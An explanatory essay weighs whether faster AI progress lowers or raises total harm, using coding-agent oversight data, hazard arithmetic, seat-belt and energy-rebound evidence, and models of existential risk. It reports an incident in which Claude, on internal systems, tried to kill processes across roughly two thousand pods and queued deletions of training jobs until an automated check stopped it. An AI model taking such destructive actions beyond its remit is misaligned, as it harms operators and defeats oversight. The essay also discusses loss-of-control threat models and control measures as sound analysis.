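# Does Faster AI Progress Make AI Safer on Balance?

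## What the question asks and the ideas it needs

Researchers, companies and governments disagree about whether faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI) lowers or raises the harm that AI does. A more capable system usually makes fewer mistakes on a given task. But people respond by giving it more and harder tasks and watching it less, so the remaining mistakes have more chances to do damage.

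Coding agents are the clearest case so far. A coding agent is an AI program that writes software and acts on the user's computer by running commands, opening files and installing other programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells one called Claude Code and also uses it in-house. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users in general also let the agent run without any manual approval more often as they gain experience, from about 20 percent of the time among those with fewer than 50 sessions to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions.

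This isn't necessarily carelessness. People will step in less if there is less to correct, and experienced users interrupt the agent more often than beginners do (in about 9 percent of turns, against 5), which Anthropic takes as a sign of active monitoring. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 203 developers, found that among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code. There is also far more code to read. One programmer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) went from committing a few hundred lines a week to 10,000 to 20,000.

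By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate is partly warranted. But Anthropic concluded that many people were approving by reflex, and on most of its subscription plans it replaced human approval with an automated check of each action as the default. People therefore check less themselves, but the total amount of checking may not have fallen. None of these figures measures how many errors got through and hurt someone, which we would need to know to say whether the better agent did less harm.

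### Three speeds

"Progress" can mean three things, which can move at different rates. Capability progress is growth in what the best AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them yet. Adoption is the spread of AI systems through work and daily life, including how many tasks people give them and which ones. Safety research covers alignment (making models pursue the aims their developers intend), interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model) and testing.

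Adoption depends on more than capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. Anthropic found that the increase was smooth, whereas better models alone should have caused a jump at each new release. The company suggests that regular users came to trust the tool and gave it more ambitious work, though the product around the model was also improving. The number of users has been growing too. Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31 percent of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59 percent did. The samples differ, so the size of the rise is uncertain, but a later Anthropic analysis also found growth, with the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that show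 coding-agent activity more than doubling since late 2025.

The speed of safety research is the hardest of the three to measure. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, but this share measures effort, not results. Safety productivity, meaning how much a month of safety research lowers the danger, matters more. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured it.

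The three speeds also depend on the same limited supply of computing power. Gan models a frontier company, one that builds the most capable systems in existence, dividing its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. In his scenario, capability research gets half, safety research gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. A rule that moved chips from customers to safety research would slow adoption, speed up safety work and leave capability research unchanged, so its effect can't be described simply as faster or slower progress.

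Some links run the other way. AI models now do some of the research that produces the next models, so gains in capability help produce further gains. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues that current models also make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, slowing capability also slows some safety research. Nielsen (2024) describes a related idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2002. The idea is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people. On that view, the difference between their speeds matters more than the speed of any one technology.

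### Use inside the company

Deployment means putting a system to use, either externally by customers or internally by the company that built it. The public mostly sees external deployment, so people can easily overlook the harm a model could do before it is released.

Anthropic gives a counterexample that involved no customers. During a long session on the company's own systems, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. An automated check stopped it.

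The distinction matters for any proposal to slow AI down. A company that delays a product launch slows external deployment, but it can still use the unreleased model to write code and run experiments that help build the next one. Some rules would limit this internal use. One option from the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals on advanced AI, would require companies to do their AI research with models that lag the frontier, by nine months in its example.

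### Errors and hazards

Everyday failures and catastrophes need different measures. The basic measure for everyday failures is the error rate, the share of tasks on which a system does something wrong or harmful. A pharmacist who fills 1,000 prescriptions and gets two wrong has an error rate of 0.2 percent. If a nurse or a patient notices one of the two mistakes, the uncaught share is one half. Severity is the average harm done by an uncaught error, which for a pharmacist might be anything from a rash to a death. Total harm is the number of tasks multiplied by the error rate, the uncaught share and the severity, so a falling error rate doesn't by itself show that total harm is falling.

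A catastrophe that can happen only once has no meaningful error rate, so the usual measure is the hazard, which is the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened before then. For example, a five-year-old car battery that still works at the start of a month may have a 2 percent chance of dying that month.

Hazards add up over time, and a short formula converts the sum into a probability. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, the sum is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is slightly below 12 percent, because each month's hazard counts only if no catastrophe happened earlier. To account for this, we can divide the year into very short slices and multiply the chances of surviving each one. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches e^(−0.12), or about 0.887, where e is about 2.718. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 − e^(−0.12), or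 about 11 percent. In general, a summed hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

The correction matters much only when the sum is large. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent over an 18-month sprint from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly all mental work. Gan converts this to a summed hazard of about 1.386, an average of 0.077 a month. The 75 percent is a judgement rather than a measurement, and converting it doesn't make it more reliable. But the monthly figure can be compared with the same group's example of a cap on risk, which is 1 percent a month for each company. The sprint's average monthly hazard would be nearly eight times that cap.

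The catastrophe in this example is loss of control, when people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Gan attributes it to misalignment, a system's tendency to act on aims that its developers or users did not intend.

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes two ways such danger arises. State hazard builds up the longer systems of a given capability exist. Step hazard comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. Gan compares them to the dangers of climbing a mountain. Every day at altitude carries some risk of a storm (state hazard), and every stretch of the climb carries some risk of a fall (step hazard). A slower climber covers the same stretches but spends more days at altitude.

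People who want to slow down need to argue more than "slower is safer", as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that using the current best system carries a hazard of 0.002 a month, and that moving to the next generation adds 0.03 once. A company that takes six months over the move accumulates 0.012 + 0.03 = 0.042, while one that takes eighteen months accumulates 0.036 + 0.03 = 0.066. The slower route is more dangerous unless the extra year of safety research cuts its total by more than a third. Whether it would depends on safety productivity, which nobody has measured.

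Older writing uses "state risk" more broadly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an asteroid strike as its example of a state risk and treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as the main step risk. Delay then gives people more time to make that step safe but leaves them exposed to other dangers for longer. Calling those other dangers "background risk" and keeping "state hazard" for the danger from existing AI systems helps avoid confusion. Waiting adds to the state hazard because those systems are already running, and to background risk because a more advanced AI that might have removed the other dangers has not been built yet.

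### Faster than what, and who is choosing

To call AI "good on net" is to compare it with an alternative. For a single task, the alternative is the person or older tool that would otherwise have done the work. The harm they would have done is displaced harm, and the AI system deserves credit for avoiding it. For the field as a whole, the alternative is a different pace of progress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that this other pace also carries risk. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who faces a small risk of death that adds up each day without surgery, or a large risk all at once from the operation. Bostrom thinks humanity has no risk-free option either, since about 170,000 people die every day as things stand.

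"Slower" is just as vague. A government could limit the training of new models while the supply of chips keeps growing, or it could limit the chips. Limiting only training creates an overhang, which is unused potential that allows a sudden jump in capability later. In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a company that would have needed half its computing power to follow its research path can follow the same path a year later with one eighth. Gan would use the spare chips for safety research, but a company free to choose could use them to advance capabilities rapidly.

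The answer also depends on whose interests count. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, says he concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring machine intelligence sooner. He was judging from an impersonal perspective, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. In the same chapter, he wrote that speed looked better for people already alive, since advanced technology might save them from dying. His 2026 paper is written from the standpoint of existing people and leaves the impersonal perspective for future work, so although it favors speed more, he hasn't clearly changed his mind.

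A researcher deciding whether to join a frontier company does not set the pace of the field. If she declines, the company will probably hire someone else, so her effect on the pace is the difference between her work and that person's. What she works on may matter more than whether she joins. She can think the field is moving too fast and still take the job if she expects to do safety work there that would otherwise go undone.

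A company has more influence, but its rivals keep developing AI when it stops. Bengio and colleagues say that as AI becomes faster and cheaper than human workers, organisations may have to deploy it widely and cut back on costly human checking, or lose out to those that do. A company might therefore judge that slowing down alone would achieve little, but that everyone slowing down together would achieve a lot. These judgments are consistent. Amodei, who heads a company that builds frontier systems, called for slower progress at the frontier in 2026.

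Separate hazards also add across companies. If three companies each keep to the cap of 0.01 a month, and each could cause a catastrophe independently of the others, the sum over a year is 0.36 and the chance of catastrophe is about 30 percent, compared with about 11 percent for one company alone. A government can consider the sum and bind every company within its borders, but it can't bind foreign ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped advancing, its closest rival would catch up in roughly a year. Gan infers that the leader's regulator can impose about a year of delay in total.

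People take four main positions on these choices. Some think faster progress is safer at every stage, because more capable systems do less harm overall. Others would move quickly to very advanced capability and then pause briefly before full deployment, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A third group supports pacing, which means limiting how fast the frontier advances so that safety research has time to catch up. A fourth would leave capability research alone and control how quickly people adopt AI systems and for which tasks.

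## How fewer errors per task can still mean more harm

A better AI system makes fewer errors per task, but people's response to it can raise the other three factors that determine total harm: the number of tasks, the share of errors that go uncaught, and the severity of those errors.

Suppose an AI system does bookkeeping for small businesses. Its first version handles 1 million tasks a year and gets 4 percent of them wrong. The businesses check its work closely and miss only 20 percent of the errors. It mostly sorts receipts, so an uncaught error does little damage, counted here as one unit of harm. The second version gets only 1 percent of its tasks wrong. Businesses now trust it with 10 million tasks a year and check its work less closely, so they miss 40 percent of the errors. They also let it pay bills and file tax returns, which doubles the average damage from an uncaught error.

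| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Error rate | 4% | 1% |
| Errors | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Uncaught share | 20% | 40% |
| Uncaught errors | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Severity (units) | 1 | 2 |
| Total harm (units) | 8,000 | 80,000 |
| Harm per task (units) | 0.008 | 0.008 |

Total harm is ten times as high, even though the system makes a quarter as many errors per task. Looser checking and more severe errors fully offset the lower error rate, so harm per task hasn't changed. The increase in total harm comes from a tenfold increase in the number of tasks.

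### When improvement lowers total harm

A fourfold cut in the error rate lowers total harm only if the other factors together grow less than fourfold. If the average harm per error stayed the same, the businesses could hand over almost 4 million tasks and still cause less total harm than before. If harm per error doubled, they could hand over almost 2 million. In the example, harm per error quadruples, so any increase in tasks raises total harm.

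The same condition can be written for an improvement of any size. Let p be the error rate, and let the number of tasks vary as p^(−η), where η (eta) measures how strongly use responds to better performance. If η is 1, halving the error rate doubles the number of tasks. If η is 0.5, halving it multiplies the tasks by about 1.4. Let harm per error, which is the uncaught share times the severity, vary as p^(−σ), where σ (sigma) measures how much more damage each error does as people trust the system more. Multiplying the parts gives

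total harm ∝ p^(−η) × p × p^(−σ) = p^(1−η−σ).

A fall in p lowers this quantity only if the exponent is positive, so η + σ must be below 1. In the bookkeeping example, η is ln 10 / ln 4, or about 1.66, and σ is exactly 1. The exponent is therefore about −1.66, and raising one quarter to that power gives the tenfold increase.

In practice, η and σ won't stay constant. Nobody uses a system that fails at everything, so it does almost no harm. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this point with planes: if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay up, we would expect people to stop flying, not to keep dying in crashes. That is a good reason to doubt that companies will deploy very unsafe AI widely. But people also fly more as planes become safer. Total harm may rise while people adopt a technology and fall once they have few tasks left to give it. If the 10 million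 bookkeeping tasks were all there were, cutting errors from 1 to 0.5 percent would halve the harm to 40,000 units, provided that checking and severity stayed the same. But severity could keep growing, because people can give a system more authority over the same tasks.

The formula also requires η and σ to measure only the changes that the improvement causes. Use grows for other reasons too, such as lower prices. Suppose the businesses would have handed over the 10 million tasks anyway, with the same loose checking and the same authority to pay bills. The first version would then have caused 10,000,000 × 0.04 × 0.4 × 2 = 320,000 units of harm, and the improvement would have prevented 240,000 of them. The before and after figures would be the same in both cases, so field data showing that use grew by a larger factor than errors per task fell wouldn't by themselves show that progress caused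 the extra harm.

### The harm that people would have done

If human bookkeepers would otherwise have done the 10 million tasks, we should also count the harm their mistakes would have caused. Suppose that harm is 0.012 units per task, or 120,000 units in total. The AI system causes 80,000, so using it reduces total harm by 40,000, even though it causes ten times as much harm as its first version.

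But cheap bookkeeping also creates work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as weekly accounts for a market stall. If half of the tasks are new, the system prevents only 60,000 units of harm and still causes 80,000, a net increase of 20,000. It breaks even when it takes over two thirds of its tasks from people, since two thirds of 0.012 is 0.008. In general, the system reduces harm only if that share exceeds its harm per task divided by people's harm per task.

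The same threshold applies to the step from the first version to the second, which adds 9 million tasks and 72,000 units of harm. People would have caused the same amount of harm by doing 6 million of those tasks, or two thirds.

Estimates of displaced harm can easily be too high because businesses are likely to hand over the simplest tasks first, and people rarely do much damage on those either. Comparing the AI system with the average bookkeeper would then credit it with preventing mistakes that few bookkeepers would have made on these tasks.

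New tasks can be worth doing even if they increase total harm, because they also do some good. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) illustrates this with an economic model of two sectors that use AI. In 25 of 27 parameter settings, a small expansion of AI capacity in one sector raised welfare. In 11 of those 25, welfare rose even though total AI misbehavior, called "diversion" in the model, increased. Expanding the other sector lowered welfare in every setting. More AI can therefore be worth the additional harm in some uses and not in others, but a model with chosen parameters doesn't show which real uses are worth it.

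### Safer cars and bolder drivers

Researchers have argued for half a century, mostly about cars, over whether people offset the benefits of safety measures by behaving less carefully, a response known as risk compensation. In 1966 the United States adopted rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in all new vehicles. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman compared the later death rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the rules, and found no benefit. He concluded that drivers had taken more risks because accidents had become less harmful to them.

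Accounts of Peltzman's claim differ on who was harmed. In an interview decades later, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he said that the rules caused more accidents but less harmful ones, leaving the number of driver deaths unchanged. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes his claim as being that more pedestrians and other non-occupants died, offsetting the lives saved inside the cars. The second version is closer to the problem with AI, where the person who trusts the system too much may not be the one who gets hurt.

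Later studies mostly found a smaller effect. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting but thought the engineering benefits were much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so belt use and deaths can rise together even if belts make nobody careless. To avoid this problem, Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used changes in belt use that followed new laws in American states between 1983 and 1997. They looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a driver's seat belt can affect only by changing how the driver behaves. Greater belt use reduced deaths among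 people in cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. A small effect could have gone undetected, since only about 5,000 of the roughly 40,000 people who died each year were outside a car.

Cohen and Einav also estimated that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. This gap could exist without bolder driving, because belt laws may mostly persuade the more cautious of the unbelted drivers, who were less likely to have fatal crashes anyway.

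Studies of other safety devices give Peltzman more support. In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) report that in their earlier study with a colleague, riskier driving appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a 2010 study of NASCAR races in which compulsory head-and-neck restraints increased the number of accidents per race but almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers. The drivers did take more risks, but the restraints still did them far more good than harm.

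Peltzman now calls his 1975 study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only the size of the response. That seems a fair summary. The car evidence gives little reason to expect people to cancel every safety gain, but it justifies including people's behavior when measuring safety.

Maheshri and Winston also argue that most car-safety research can't measure the response. Crash tests leave out the driver's choices, and police reports cover only crashes, so they contain no record of belted drivers who avoided one. Laboratory tests of an AI model have a similar gap, because they hold fixed the tasks it receives and how much people check its work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common score for a model's accuracy, makes the comparison with seat belts directly and argues that engineers can judge safety only in the context of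 use.

In the seat-belt data, deaths per mile driven fell between 1983 and 1997, but Cohen and Einav saw no clear trend in the number of deaths, because people drove more. Much of that extra driving would have happened without seat belts. But making something cheaper to use can itself increase use, an effect economists have studied most closely with energy.

### Rebound in energy use

When a car needs less fuel per mile, driving becomes cheaper and people drive more. They may also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to make, or buy more fuel because lower demand has brought its price down. Economists call the combined effect rebound and express it as a percentage of the expected savings. If halving the fuel a car needs per mile is expected to cut fuel use from 100 units to 50, a rebound of 60 percent means fuel use falls only to 80. If all of the rebound came from extra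 driving, η would be about 0.68. A rebound above 100 percent means greater efficiency raises energy use, which corresponds to an η above 1.

*Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may erode more than half of the expected energy savings. In the 21 studies that simulated whole economies, the mean rebound was 58 percent and the median was 55 percent. The other 12 had a mean of 71 percent. These averages are rough, since the simulations depend heavily on assumptions about how easily producers can switch between energy and other inputs.

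Most estimates of rebound are below 100 percent, so efficiency usually still saves energy. But one study of Scotland put rebound above 130 percent, while a study of the whole United Kingdom found about 30 percent. Brockway and colleagues attribute most of the difference to exports. Scotland sells a lot of electricity to England and Wales, so cheaper Scottish electricity meets a large demand from outside.

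By this standard, the bookkeeping example is extreme. The fall in errors alone would have saved 6,000 units of harm, cutting the total from 8,000 to 2,000. The growth in tasks alone gives a rebound of 300 percent, and all the changes together give 1,300 percent. Anyone who thinks AI behaves like the example has to explain why it should respond so much more strongly than energy use usually does. One possible explanation is that households in rich countries already had heating and cars when these became more efficient, whereas AI systems still do only a small part of the work that people might give them. That would make AI more like Scottish electricity, and the strong response should then weaken as new tasks run out.

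Companies can offset safety measures too. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it to a particular field. A regulator sets a minimum safety standard, and the creator then decides how safe to make the general-purpose system. In the model, a weak standard that binds only the specialist can make the adapted system less safe than no standard at all, presumably because the creator leaves more of the safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both companies improve both safety and performance.

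### Postponing failure until it is worse

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue that safety work can do harm by letting AI systems become more powerful before they fail. They present this as a puzzle, since the reasoning seems sound but the conclusion seems absurd, though they think the argument survives the obvious replies.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't stop her from falling, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a possible death.

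The argument about AI has the same form. Its first premise is that a serious failure will happen, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The second is that the more powerful we expect AI to be at its first serious failure, the worse we should expect the world to be. The third is that safety measures raise that expected power. If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, we shouldn't provide those safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt many ordinary precautions, such as sterilizing a scalpel, because they don't help the object become more dangerous over time.

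The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a failure would do 100 units of damage without some safety measure and 300 with it. If failure is certain either way, the measure triples the damage. But if failure is certain without the measure and less than one-third likely with it, the measure reduces the expected damage. The argument therefore needs evidence that safety work can't lower the chance of failure by much.

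Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons why it might not. First, every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or devices. Second, safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as a smaller target is harder to hit, while doing damage takes no such precision. Third, if people use AI to protect themselves from AI, the balance will fluctuate, and even a brief lapse late in the process could be disastrous. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of a related paper, add that AI systems may well form goals that conflict with human ones.

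These reasons make some risk at any given time likely, but they don't make failure certain. If the hazard stays at 0.001 a year for 5,000 years, it sums to 5, and the chance of failure is over 99 percent. If it starts at 0.001 a year and halves every century, it never reaches zero, but the sum never exceeds 0.2 and the chance of ever failing stays below about 18 percent. The argument therefore requires a lower limit on the hazard that no later progress can remove. The dependence on fallible people makes such a limit plausible but doesn't prove it exists.

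Even if later failures would otherwise be worse, it may be possible to limit their damage, just as a climber who uses chalk to prevent falls can also have a safety net. Cappelen and colleagues answer that such measures have the same weaknesses as prevention and can do harm by changing when failures occur. Suppose that damage equals the square of a system's power, so a failure at power 5 does 25 units of damage. If a safety measure makes the failure equally likely to come at power 2 or at power 8, the average power is still 5, but the average damage rises to (4 + 64) / 2 = 34.

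This result depends on damage growing without limit. If no failure can do more than 30 units, the average becomes (4 + 30) / 2 = 17, and spreading out the failures helps. The paper accepts a similar limit for its climber, since above a certain height every fall kills her and going higher makes no difference. It also concedes that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea, because they make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she falls. An automated check that blocks an AI agent's dangerous actions might be such a handle. It encourages people to leave the agent alone for longer, but it can also stop some of the damage.

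The argument is also only about the first failure, while total harm includes all of them. The paper discusses a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, doing so makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly. It also reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000, so we should do it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that with AI the later disasters aren't certain, and that a small early one might prompt precautions that prevent a larger one. That is possible, but the benefit of an early failure then depends on people learning from it. If the climber breaks her ankle and starts up the same rock a month later, refusing her the chalk has done little good.

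Some safety work probably does lead to more powerful AI. A model that follows instructions reliably is easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a more capable successor. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that work aimed at improving a safety score can also advance general capabilities, and recommends choosing safety research that avoids this. The effect of safety research also depends on what companies would do without it. A commenter on the forum post by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne observed that developers seem to be rushing ahead even where they know of no promising way to align their systems. If so, withholding safety research would leave AI just as powerful, with less protection against harm.

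Another commenter objected that the paper overlooks the main safety measure under discussion, pausing or halting development. Halting keeps the climber near the ground, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it. Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their conclusion.

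## The case that faster progress is safer

People who favor faster progress argue that waiting for a better system does harm. In the meantime, people keep relying on what they have now, which may be worse, and they remain exposed to dangers that more advanced technology could remove. Someone who makes this argument can still accept that AI systems do harm, and even that total harm may rise for a while as use grows.

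### Waiting for a nearly perfect car

Driverless cars are the simplest example. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, and human error causes over 90 percent of crashes. A car that is only slightly safer than the average driver should save lives as soon as people buy it, whereas a rule that keeps it off the road until it is nearly perfect leaves people driving themselves. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND, estimates how many lives could be lost by waiting.

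In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10 percent safer than the average driver. They become about 90 percent safer by 2035 and cover 80 percent of all miles by 2060. By 2070 they have saved an estimated 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Drivers then switch faster, so the cars reach 80 percent of miles in 30 years instead of 40, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

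An early start helps partly because the cars learn from the miles they drive, but that can't be the main reason for the difference between these two scenarios. The early cars reach the road twenty years before the late ones but become nearly perfect only about five years sooner.

Kalra and Groves ran their model for 500 possible futures. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes a passage from their full report that compares releasing the cars when they are 10 percent safer with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. The early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions in the short term and in all conditions in the long term. The model accounts for people driving more once cars drive themselves, which matters most at the start. Driving only about 11 percent further cancels the gain from a car that is 10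 percent safer per mile, while a car that is 90 percent safer would have to travel ten times as far.

The main objection is that people tolerate fewer mistakes from machines than from other people. Kalra agrees that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, which might lead to more deaths than anything else. She concludes that the right time to release the cars is probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". She also points out that there is no accepted way to tell how safe a car is before people use it widely. A regulator who means to approve cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers might approve some that are worse.

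The argument applies well to an AI system that checks prescriptions, because the alternative is a person who also makes mistakes. It is much weaker for work that nobody would otherwise have done, because any harm the AI causes there is added harm and doesn't replace harm caused by people. Engineers can also fix the fault and carry on after a car crash, which may not be possible after a loss of control over an AI system. The RAND result is about when to release a product, so it is more relevant to adoption than to capability progress. It supports faster research only because faster research would produce a car worth releasing sooner.

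### Getting through the dangerous period sooner

The case that faster progress makes catastrophes less likely starts from the dangers that already exist. Stopping research wouldn't remove nuclear weapons, for example. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses this idea in an economic model of existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss.

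They first assume that the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Some levels may be worse than others. For example, people may be able to engineer viruses before they can detect new diseases early. But as long as technology keeps advancing, the world passes through each level only once. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level, and v(A) the speed at which the world moves through it. The summed hazard is

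H = ∫ δ(A) / v(A) dA.

Doubling the speed at every level halves H, even if the next few levels are more dangerous than the present one. If the hazard never falls far enough, H is infinite and a catastrophe will happen eventually at either speed. Stopping for good is the worst choice, because the world would stay at one level and face some hazard every year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard might well be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in disaster.

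This doesn't explain why the hazard should ever fall. Their answer is that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they give up a larger share of their income for protection. In the model, society chooses a number x between 0 and 1, which is the share of its possible consumption that it actually consumes. The hazard is proportional to

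A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Since α is positive, new technology makes the world more dangerous if nobody responds. Since β is larger than α, a society can always reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its extra income on safety. At first, people give up no consumption for safety, and the hazard rises. Later they lower x, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in pollution, which worsens as a country industrializes and then improves as it grows rich. Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. It must be above 1, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence supports this.

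Their worked example sets γ at 1.5, economic growth at 2 percent a year and today's hazard at 0.1 percent a year. The hazard starts to fall after about 25 years, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is about 65 percent. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by only about 0.7 percentage points. The jump lowers the summed hazard by about 0.011, so people would be less safe overall if making the jump added more than that to the hazard.

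Such an added danger is a step hazard, and an invented example shows how much it matters. Suppose an AI company needs 24 months to reach very advanced AI, with a state hazard of 0.02 a month and a total step hazard of 0.5. Its rival gets there in 12 months.

| | Slow | Fast | Slow, with productive safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| State hazard | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Step hazard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
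| Summed hazard | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Chance of catastrophe | 62% | 52% | 52% |

Speed halves the state hazard and, on an assumption Gan also makes, doesn't change the step hazard. That lowers the chance of catastrophe by ten percentage points. But if the slower company uses its extra year for research that halves the step hazard, the two paths are about equally dangerous. The advantage of speed also disappears if rushing raises the step hazard to 0.74, because the fast path then has the same total hazard as the slow one, 0.98.

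Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this possibility by making the hazard depend on v^ζ, where v is the speed of progress and ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard responds to it. If policy doesn't change, the danger of passing through a given level then varies as v^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, each new technology brings its own risk whenever it arrives, so speed makes no difference. If ζ is 2, going twice as fast doubles the danger. People may respond to faster change by taking more precautions, and in the model this often makes speed safer again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against relying on that result, because it assumes that one precaution can cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new viruses works that way, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

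The revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can also be finite, so growth can be too fast. This is a strong argument against stopping technology permanently, but a much weaker one against slowing AI down, because nobody knows whether AI is moving slower or faster than the safest rate. A temporary slowdown can create an overhang, but that danger depends on how governments design the slowdown.

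The model also assumes that everything affecting risk speeds up together, whereas AI companies mainly speed up AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which speeding up technology alone makes catastrophe more likely. The danger from technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time in years, while safety measures reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)² regardless of how fast technology moves. If k is below 1, the hazard summed over all time is 1/(1 − k). Raising k from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the sum from 2 to 4 and cuts the chance of survival from about 14 percent to 2 percent. If k reaches 1, catastrophe is certain. Laws and treaties probably behave at least partly like these safety measures, because faster chips don't make legislators work faster.

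They reply that good policy depends partly on technology. People who expect to be richer soon have more reason to protect that future now, so faster growth can lead to stricter rules even before the wealth arrives. But this assumes that whoever sets policy balances safety against consumption sensibly. *Summary*, a forum digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports his objection that real behavior may not be optimal. He also objected that an earlier version of the model tied the danger to consumption, when technology is the more plausible source. The 2024 version addresses the second objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology, but it still assumes a sensible planner.

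Competition is the most obvious reason to doubt that assumption. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can make countries spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. Companies may face a similar problem. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though they expect to lose on balance from reaching AGI.

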